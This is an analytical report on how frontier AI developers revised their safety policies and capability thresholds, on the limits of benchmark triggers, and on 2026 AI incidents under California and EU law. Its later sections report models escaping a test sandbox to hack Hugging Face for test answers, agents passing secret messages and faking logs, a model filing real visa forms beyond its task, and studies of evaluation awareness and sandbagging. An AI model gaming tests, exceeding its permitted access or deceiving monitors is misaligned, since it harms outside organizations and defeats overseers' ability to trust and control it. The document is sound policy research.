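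Governments also let companies keep setting their own thresholds. In 2025 there was a practical case for this, since the companies had the models, the testers and most of the relevant experience. As a result, a law could require a company to set a threshold without anyone in government having decided how much danger was acceptable.

### Early revisions: evidence, cost and convenience

Anthropic made its first major revision in October 2024, and most of the changes seem to have been a response to experience. The company downgraded the threshold for a model's ability to copy itself to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing. It had originally included the threshold as a placeholder while it worked out the real threats, and now believed that the abilities did not justify ASL-3 safeguards at the levels it had chosen. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up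 AI research.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer after finding that nobody could confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold. In a review of its own compliance, Anthropic also admitted that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. There was no way to measure whether a model was inside the buffer, although the figure had looked like an engineering tolerance.

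Workload played a part too. Anthropic extended the longest gap between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that its teams were rushing tests instead of improving them. The explanation is believable, but Anthropic had recently finished one round three days late, so it was not well placed to judge whether the deadline was too strict.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each new level before reaching the one below it. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be excellent at biology and mediocre at hacking, so a single set of levels was never a good description of it. After this change, the names of the safeguards were almost all that remained of the biosafety analogy.

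OpenAI's revision of April 2025 was broader. The company removed the low and medium levels, which had little effect on what it did, and kept high and critical. It stopped tracking persuasion, which it left to its usage policies, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for research. It also made AI self-improvement a separate tracked risk. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI disclosed the change publicly and the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

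Simplifying the levels was mostly an administrative change. OpenAI added the clause about other developers in response to competition, and said so openly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to a less visible change, which was that the company no longer promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models as it had before. The removal of persuasion looks odd in retrospect, because three months later the EU's Code made harmful manipulation one of its four risks, and in September Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for it.

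On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4 and put the ASL-3 safeguards into use for the first time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it.

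Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people gaining unguarded access to a model, and that a jailbreak (a way of getting around the model's safeguards) was more likely to cause this than a theft. That is a reasonable argument about terrorists with little training. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, and added it to the policy only when it would soon have had to take on the burden of guarding against insiders.

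### Dropping the promise to pause

Despite these changes, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the company's central promise not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic abandoned that promise on 24 February 2026.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) listed safeguards in two columns. One covered what Anthropic planned to do regardless of what others did. The other covered measures the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For a model that could automate AI research, for example, the industry column called for security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers, including top-tier states, while Anthropic itself promised ambitious research on security.

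The argument was that total risk depends on every developer. If one stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive had told TIME there was no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that, without regulation, no company could slow down alone.

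By 2026, therefore, Anthropic was citing competition from ordinary commercial rivals as its reason for loosening its restrictions, though it acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. In 2023, it had imagined loosening them because of a reckless rival only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. It had also refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own, so as to avoid a "race to the bottom".

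Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as keeping what had worked and improving what had not. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. The critics have the stronger argument on whether Anthropic broke its word. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing has serious drawbacks, and falling behind competitors is the most obvious one. Anthropic may still be right that keeping the promise would have made the world less safe, but that was a reason not to make it in 2023.

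Anthropic replaced its old promise with conditional ones. If it clearly leads in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is roughly level with its rivals and one of them lacks strong safety measures. That is probably the most likely case, given how many companies train frontier models.

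The company can still stop voluntarily, and a revision in April made this explicit. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (how well a model's aims match what its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. A voluntary delay can be as useful as a compulsory one while it lasts, but outsiders could not have predicted this one from the policy and have no grounds to object if the company never delays again.

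With this change, all three companies had made at least some safeguards depend on their rivals' actions. Google DeepMind had done so in February 2025, when it described its measures as recommendations for the industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. The Seoul commitments contained no such condition.

### The threshold that kept moving

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the best place to look for a company moving a line as it approaches.

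| Version | What would count |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Significantly advancing AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Doubling it compared with both the pace expected without AI's help and the fastest sustained pace seen before |

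The entry-level threshold was the first to cause problems. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy omitted the threshold. The omission relieved Anthropic of few obligations, although it looks bad. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to publish an analysis of the dangers from models pursuing their own aims, but it had already promised similar reports for all its stronger models. Version 3.0 also made regular risk reports a general requirement.

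The later definitions are more exact but also harder to apply. If developers normally triple both their compute and their efficiency in a year, effective compute rises ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less, since they would still have to wait for experiments to run.

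The July revision addressed a subtler case, in which AI tools double the pace of progress but a chip shortage halves it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

That revision took effect on 8 July, one week before the date as of which Anthropic's next risk report assessed its models. The company disclosed the change in a section of its *Risk Report* (2026). According to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures.

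METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought in November that they did seem to have crossed it. METR's broader estimate was that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful.

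On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the earlier one concerned a single model and the later one concerned the direction of the company's research. Outsiders can't check the forecasts because Anthropic kept some of them confidential.

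Anthropic's conduct in November does not fully fit the account of a company moving its own threshold. In August, Mowshowitz had predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expected developers to respond if a model was obviously risky but stayed below the threshold. In November, Anthropic had an argument ready that it was still below the threshold, but did not use it. As of 2 December, it had not rewritten the threshold either, and still listed the July version as current.

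But the announcement committed Anthropic to much less than it would have a year earlier. The 2025 policy would have barred the company from continuing to train or deploy such models without adequate safeguards. The 2026 policy requires it to carry out its own plans, such as keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for threats, and to get an outside review of its risk reports if they are heavily redacted. A company may be more willing to disclose that it has crossed a threshold when doing so doesn't force it to stop training or deploying its models.

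### What has lasted, and why

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026, so the wording is not locked in. The list of dangers has also changed. Anthropic's 2026 tables have no separate row for cyberattacks, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have dropped nuclear weapons from their main thresholds. Help with biological weapons has been the most stable item. Anthropic still uses the test it adopted in October 2024, which is whether a model can significantly help someone with a basic technical background. It may have kept this test because it has had safeguards in place for that level since Claude Opus 4 and so has little to gain from changing it.

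Anthropic did change its threshold for new kinds of weapon in May 2026. The February version covered models that significantly helped well-supported teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The May version covers damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but only if the model can stand in for one of the few hundred or so specialists whom such a team would otherwise need. The revision lowered the amount of harm required but seems to have raised the amount of help required, so it is hard to classify as simply stricter or looser.

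Companies have kept the same basic approach through every revision. They describe a dangerous ability in words, decide for themselves whether a model has it, and link it to safeguards. Anthropic has moved furthest from the original version. It found lists of required controls for future levels "overly rigid" and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make that its models are safe, but its policy still begins with a table of capability thresholds.

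Part of the explanation may be that capability tiers are useful, since any policy that requires stronger precautions as models improve must specify when they apply. Anthropic recognizes that the argument-based alternative has a weakness too, because developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. METR encountered this problem when it examined the company's February 2026 risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but judged the published evidence inadequate to establish it. Someone independent needs to judge such arguments, and so far few people outside the companies can.

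Regulation now gives companies another reason to keep tiers. A developer that signed the Code would have to define tiers for the EU's four risks even if it wanted to use numerical estimates of risk instead. Anthropic already separates its voluntary policy from the documents it writes to comply with laws such as SB 53. It can therefore experiment with the voluntary policy, but the legal documents could keep using tiers after the company stops relying on them. That would be closer to lock-in than anything in companies' voluntary policies, but it hasn't happened yet.

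Easy revision has been valuable where the original rule was a guess. Anthropic dropped its unmeasurable buffer in 13 months, while legislators were still copying the executive order's placeholder two years after it appeared. But the same companies can also revise a clear rule that has become burdensome. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting a trust set up to protect the company's mission, and the company publishes each new version by the day it takes effect. SB 53 requires less, so a developer could loosen its framework, release a model that the old version would have held back, and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change.

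## Can a test score tell when a model has become dangerous?

Capability tiers describe dangers in words, so a developer needs a way to decide whether a new model fits the description. Developers can't give the model to amateurs to see whether they can build a weapon. They can run studies with harmless stand-ins, but these take a lot of specialists' time. Developers therefore usually start with a benchmark that a computer can mark, and use a benchmark trigger to decide when to look more closely.

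### How a benchmark trigger works

Developers treat a low score as ruling out a danger. Making a biological weapon takes specialist knowledge, some of which people learn in a laboratory and rarely write down. A model that can't answer questions about this work is unlikely to be much help to someone who lacks that knowledge. The developer can then release the model with ordinary safeguards and skip the expensive studies.

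A high score supports a much weaker conclusion than a low one. Besides knowledge, an attacker needs materials, equipment, practical skill and some way of noticing mistakes, and a question-and-answer test measures none of these. Similarly, someone who passes the written part of a driving test may still be unable to drive. A high score is therefore a reason for further study, and its findings should determine the safeguards.

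To illustrate the difference, suppose that 10 out of 100 models could give real help with a weapon. All 10 score above the trigger, and so do 30 of the 90 harmless models. A low score rules out danger in this example, because the 60 models below the trigger are all harmless. Only a quarter of the 40 models above it are dangerous.

The trigger becomes less useful as models improve, because more harmless models reach it. If 85 of the 90 harmless models do, a low score still shows that a model is harmless, but only five models get one. About one in ten of the 95 models that reach the trigger are dangerous, which is roughly the proportion the developer knew before running the test.

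### What the tests contain

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test of this kind, with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. WMDP stands for "weapons of mass destruction proxy". The team asked about neighboring knowledge in place of questions that would be hazardous to publish. When the test came out, GPT-4 could already answer about 82% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, which left little room to set a trigger above GPT-4's score.

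Li and colleagues also used the questions to study "unlearning", which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. This makes a low score harder to interpret, because a developer could train away the answers to the published questions and leave much related knowledge in place.

*Cybench* (2024) uses tasks instead of questions. Its 40 tasks come from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. The human baseline for each task is the fastest team's time, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Of the models first tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 17.5% of the tasks without hints, and no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. About a year later, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 76.5% of the tasks, given ten attempts at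 each.

By September 2026 the company had moved on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report it published with the model, gives results on four other hacking tests and none on Cybench. (Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, with fewer safeguards, for vetted users.)

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, covers practical problems in virus laboratories. It has 279 questions, 172 of which need an image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the first open model from the American company Reflection AI. Many questions require selecting all the true statements in a list and no false ones, so guessing rarely works. Expert virologists average 22.1% on the whole test and 21.1% on the questions without images.

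OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% when the test appeared in April 2025, about twice the experts' average. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September 2026. These models probably aren't better virologists than the experts, since the test covers only the knowledge part of the job. But Anthropic uses the experts' average as its trigger, and its recent models score far above that while still falling more than 40 points short of a perfect score.

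### How quickly a fixed scale runs out

Humanity's Last Exam collects very hard questions from many academic fields because models had become too good at earlier exams. It gives a good idea of how fast models are improving, though it doesn't test whether they are dangerous. In the paper that introduced it in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%.

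That is a gain of 66 points in 22 months, or about 3 points a month. The comparison overstates the gain a little because the later model could use tools. Anthropic keeps a blocklist for the exam, presumably of websites where a model could look up the answers. If progress had been steady, models would have gone from far below a 50% trigger to permanently above it in about 14 months. California would need longer than that to change a definition under SB 53.

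Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on five automated measures of biological risk, each with a trigger it had defined. The first three concern known weapons and the last two new ones.

| Test | Trigger | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| VCT | At least 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Getting past DNA screening | All 10 pathogens, by at least one method | 1 of 10 |
| Designing RNA sequences | Better than 75% of 57 human participants | Above the trigger |
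| Predicting which virus shells will assemble | Better, by reasoning alone, than a specialized protein model | Above the trigger |

The model passed four of the five tests. It did not pass the DNA test, in which a model designs fragments that should assemble into a virus but escape the checks that DNA suppliers run. Anthropic trusts this test least and plans to drop it. The automatic marking can pass designs that wouldn't work in biology and fail some that might, so the only low score in the table is not very reassuring.

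The last two results show that a high score alone does not establish that a model is dangerous. Mythos 5.1 passed both triggers for new weapons, but Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the corresponding threshold. The company calls these tests early indicators that are necessary but insufficient, and it based its decision mainly on what human testers found.

Anthropic dropped many of its automated tests of AI research for Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human results on them. The pattern extends beyond Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute tested more than 30 systems and reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that they matched or surpassed human experts in a growing number of fields. Once models pass a human baseline, it can no longer serve as a trigger for later models.

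### The decision of May 2025

Anthropic had already faced this problem with Claude Opus 4. It had released its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with ordinary safeguards because that model was far enough below the threshold for weapons help. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, including some about acquiring a virus. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

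The company wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for its third level of safeguards on Opus 4. It applied them as a precaution, without concluding that the model was dangerous, and kept studying it. If the study showed that ordinary safeguards were enough, the company might go back to them. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less and did not approach the threshold, so the tests still showed a difference between the two models.

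The scores may have mattered less than this account suggests. Anthropic had decided after Claude 3.7 Sonnet to give its next most advanced model stronger protections, even without showing that they were necessary. It wanted to prepare early and practice running them.

On a generous reading, the trigger worked, because caution is sensible once a test that can only rule out a danger no longer does so. Caution has a drawback, since filters that block dangerous requests inevitably block some legitimate ones too. But the more expensive study that was meant to follow and settle the matter has never produced a clear answer. Sixteen months later, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 passed the same threshold, and treated the model as though it did.

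By then the VCT result could hardly affect what the company did about known weapons, because the safeguards were already on. The harder judgment was now about new weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold for new weapons but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It then restricted access to some biology research abilities in both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 without finding that either had crossed the threshold, which looks a lot like what it did in May 2025 one tier lower.

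### Noise, prompting and tools

A score near the trigger can be above or below it by luck. Take a test with 100 questions and a trigger at 50%, and a model that would get 45% of all such questions right. The standard deviation of its score is

√(100 × 0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 5 questions

so 50 correct answers is only one standard deviation above the 45 it would get on average. The model will reach the trigger about 18% of the time, or a little more than one time in six. A model whose true rate is 55% will fall short about 13% of the time.

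Developers often test several versions of a model during training, and each test is another chance to cross the trigger by luck. If five versions all had a true rate of 45%, and their errors were independent, at least one would cross the trigger about 64% of the time. On a longer test of 1,000 questions, a single version with the same true rate would reach the trigger less than one time in a thousand.

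When Anthropic updated the software that runs the VCT, Claude Opus 5's score dropped from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order. Anthropic saw no meaningful difference in ability, which seems right because the sampling error on 279 questions is about 3 percentage points. The change could not have affected any decision, since both models scored far above 22.1%.

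Prompting and tools are a bigger problem than noise, because they shift a model's true rate instead of scattering scores around it. Suppose that clearer instructions, a search engine or more time to reason would raise the model from 45% to 55%. Its chance of reaching the trigger would then rise from 18% to about 87%. A longer test with the original set-up would only measure the 45% more precisely, while an attacker could spend months finding the set-up that gets 55%.

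The number of attempts matters in the same way. A model that solves a hacking task one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. A hacker can benefit from repeated tries because it is usually obvious when a break-in has worked, but someone with ten different laboratory protocols may have no way to tell which one is right. Ten attempts is therefore reasonable on Cybench but probably too many for a virology test.

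Anthropic compared two versions of its RNA test, in which a model studies sequences and their measured scores and then designs better ones. In the basic version, Mythos 5.1 had two hours and a million tokens. In the other, it had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight marked reports from an older model's attempts. It did better on every measure in the second version, but the comparison doesn't show which change mattered because they were all made at once.

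Safeguards lower a model's test scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when outsiders tested Fable 5, it either refused the questions its safeguards flagged or handed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8, depending on how the testers accessed it. An evaluator could count the refusals as failures or accept the other model's answers, but neither method measures Fable 5's own ability. Anthropic gets around this by testing a "helpful-only" version without the usual safety training, though even that version occasionally refused or did badly on a small share of the biology tasks.

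### When a model suspects that it is being tested

A low score also means little unless the model was trying to do well. Models now often recognize when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in British government tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

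In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) discusses a stricter measure, which counts the cases where a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested rather than only considering it. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to find cases where Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test and this affected a real choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts from its behavior audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed as a result. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the published results are too good or roughly right.

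Those figures come from tests of behavior, where the worry is that a model acts well only while someone is watching. In a test of dangerous knowledge, the worry is sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. Models can sandbag when instructed to. But CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the trends report, explains that AISI had no evidence of them doing it spontaneously. That finding is now a year old and covers models weaker than today's.

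Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found no sandbagging either. But Anthropic ranked the model among the most capable it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, one of the places where testers would look for signs of sandbagging. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the research behind AISI's post, found that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

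Sandbagging would weaken the stronger of the two inferences, that a model scoring below the trigger is not dangerous. In the example of 100 models, suppose that two of the ten dangerous ones deliberately score below the trigger. The group below the trigger would then have 62 models, and the two dangerous ones, about 3% of the group, would be released with only ordinary safeguards. Sandbagging affects the inference from a high score much less, because a model can hide knowledge more easily than it can fake it.

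For biology, this currently makes little difference because the leading models score high and already have the stronger safeguards. It matters more for a company that hopes a low score will show that its weaker model isn't dangerous, and for any new test on which the leading models still do badly.

### Why old tests stay in use

Developers keep using older tests partly because the results can be compared. A score of 58% on the VCT can be set against the scores of virologists and earlier models, whereas a new test has no earlier scores. Anthropic has found that two newer measures on the RNA test separate recent models better than the original ones. It still applies its triggers to the original measures, to stay consistent with earlier reports and with how the human participants were marked. It also published the DNA results one more time "for completeness".

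Reusing an old test also saves work. Somebody once had to recruit virologists and mark their answers, but a developer can now run the VCT without repeating that work. Reflection AI was still relying on it in November 2026, a year and a half after o3 had scored twice the experts' average. Each new user makes the test a bit more useful to the next one by adding another score to compare with, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

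Official texts, including Annex XIII of the EU AI Act and one draft of SB 1047, also refer to benchmarks, but in general terms. This supports the practice of testing and leaves people free to change the tests. A law that named the VCT and set the threshold at 22.1% would have been out of date almost immediately.

None of this amounts to lock-in. Anthropic dropped its AI research tests once they stopped being informative, and it didn't need a legislature's vote to do so. The VCT trigger is a better example of drift, since the threshold hasn't changed but a high score that was once a warning is now routine.

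The tests' short useful life counts against using them instead of training compute as a first filter, because a regulator would have to keep finding new tests and human baselines. Compute thresholds also go out of date, but a regulator can update one by changing the number.

### What is replacing them

The most direct replacement is an uplift trial. Researchers give one group the model and another group only ordinary resources such as the internet, set both groups a harmless task that resembles part of the dangerous one, and compare the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists two such trials in biology alongside the automated tests.

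Trials measure something much closer to the danger than test scores do, but they need a lot of people. Suppose 10% of participants succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 200 people in each group. If the success rates are 1% and 2%, they need about 2,300 in each. Researchers can use fewer people if they grade written plans instead, but a plan, like a test score, is a proxy. Anthropic sometimes skips these trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment.

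Expert red-teaming needs fewer people. For Mythos 5.1, specialists worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights at the level of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third chemist gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4.

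Anthropic's decision on new weapons rests largely on these sessions. The testers found that the model offered few new ideas, its plans were overoptimistic, and it made mistakes that only an expert would catch. These findings are far more informative than a percentage. But the panel is small and its members' scores can differ by almost the whole scale, so a different third chemist might have changed the result.

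The company also ran a defensive exercise in which five biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, spent 16 hours on the task of protecting crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the five teams had expertise in plant disease. Those two teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell them from the other three, and the best team without that expertise beat one of them on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. These results are slightly at odds with the conclusion that Mythos 5.1 can't replace scarce experts, though five teams are too few to settle the question.

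Broader capability indices avoid a fixed ceiling. They combine many benchmarks on one scale, as Ho and colleagues did, so researchers can add harder tests as the old ones become too easy. Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's index and scores Mythos 5.1 at 162, with a 95% interval from 158 to 169. Such an index measures general ability, so developers can't use it to determine whether a model knows how to grow a virus. It is more useful for the threshold on automated AI research, which depends partly on how fast models are improving. On Anthropic's index, Mythos 5.1 is above the long-run trend but roughly in line with Claude models since April 2026, and Anthropic took this to mean that progress had not sped up further.

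## Did the AI incidents of 2026 fall within the definitions?

The early definitions had to be based on guesses about how AI would first cause serious trouble. It was mostly expected to come from the largest models, after public release, and to involve injuries or enormous damage. In 2026, models from two leading companies acted against outside organizations during tests, which gave officials real cases to compare with the definitions.

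### What happened

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to find the answers or learn how OpenAI would score the test. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for an August hearing, reports 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. At least one of the models was already public and at least one was not. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

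Anthropic then reviewed its own hacking tests and found that Claude models had three times entered other organizations' systems without permission. The company disclosed more incidents in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Fortune reported another case from July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders.

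### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable in California?

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" involving one of their frontier models. The California Legislature gave the term four meanings:

1. Someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage).
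3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" doesn't count.

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He was almost certainly right under the first three meanings, because nobody is known to have been hurt and four days inside a software platform presumably caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

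The fourth meaning is harder to dismiss, and accounts of the law tend to omit it or overstate its exclusion for tests. The Assembly's briefing paper lists only death, injury and damage above $1 billion. The exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. But KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

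There was also evidence of deception. METR, which investigated with OpenAI's permission, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The remaining question is whether the behavior showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and SB 53 has no measure of "materially". The state could reasonably answer no because the agents were trying to get a test result, or yes because about 700 agents joined an attack on another company and a similar group might one day have a worse target.

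Snow spoke before METR published its findings in late August. In September, a spokesperson for his office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but it doesn't address the fourth meaning. The attack was at least arguably reportable, although the office's reading applies in practice unless a court or the Attorney General disagrees.

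If the attack had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to tell the state within 15 days of discovering it. The company announced its findings on 21 July, so the report would have been due no later than 5 August, in time for the hearing on 10 August. The public would not have seen it, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed.

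Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policies. In this case the evidence came from Hugging Face, from OpenAI's own account and from investigators whom OpenAI chose to admit. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

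### Did the compute threshold matter?

None of Anthropic's disclosed cases appears to meet the first three meanings either, and a misdirected visa form falls well short of the fourth. Some would also have been exempt because the duty to report covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Haiku 4.5 is very probably below that threshold. If McCandlish is right that most of the Claude models of 2026 are also below it, the duty doesn't cover most of what Anthropic's models do, however serious it is. SB 53 encourages companies to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it.

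The same law's whistleblower protections use a second definition of a critical safety incident. This definition covers any general-purpose model, whatever its training compute, and counts property damage as well as injury when someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters. An employee who manages these risks at a frontier developer therefore has legal protection when warning the state about a dangerous model below the compute threshold, but the employer has no duty to report an incident involving that model.

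Small models can cause trouble without any frontier developer being involved. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The demonstration was research, but if someone used such a worm in an attack, there might be no company with a duty to report it. The early focus on large companies was reasonable, since the most serious known incident of the year did come from a leading developer, but it was less reasonable to assume that only these companies' largest models would misbehave.

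### Was it reportable in Europe?

Whether a model has been released matters much more under the EU AI Act than under SB 53. California's duty to report also applies during development, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved a company's internal use of a model. In Europe, Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the EU market, that is, first makes it available there. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought this exemption put the companies' tests outside the Act.

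Their argument is strong for OpenAI's unreleased model but much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, if that model was already available in Europe at the time of the attack. The exemption doesn't cover testing in "real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. That definition fits an escape poorly, even if the test spilled onto the internet. Recital 114, under which developers should manage systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, counts against their argument, but a recital can only help a court interpret an article and can't override it.

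Europe's definition of a serious incident covers more kinds of harm than California's. It includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies may therefore depend on what the models took. KQED reported soon after the attack that nobody yet knew whether they had taken customers' data. The voluntary Code of Practice goes further and calls for signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

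GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified the European authorities, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI had to. GovAI's larger complaint is that the European rules don't require an independent investigation after a company reports. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, so the dispute about the exemption may get an official answer.

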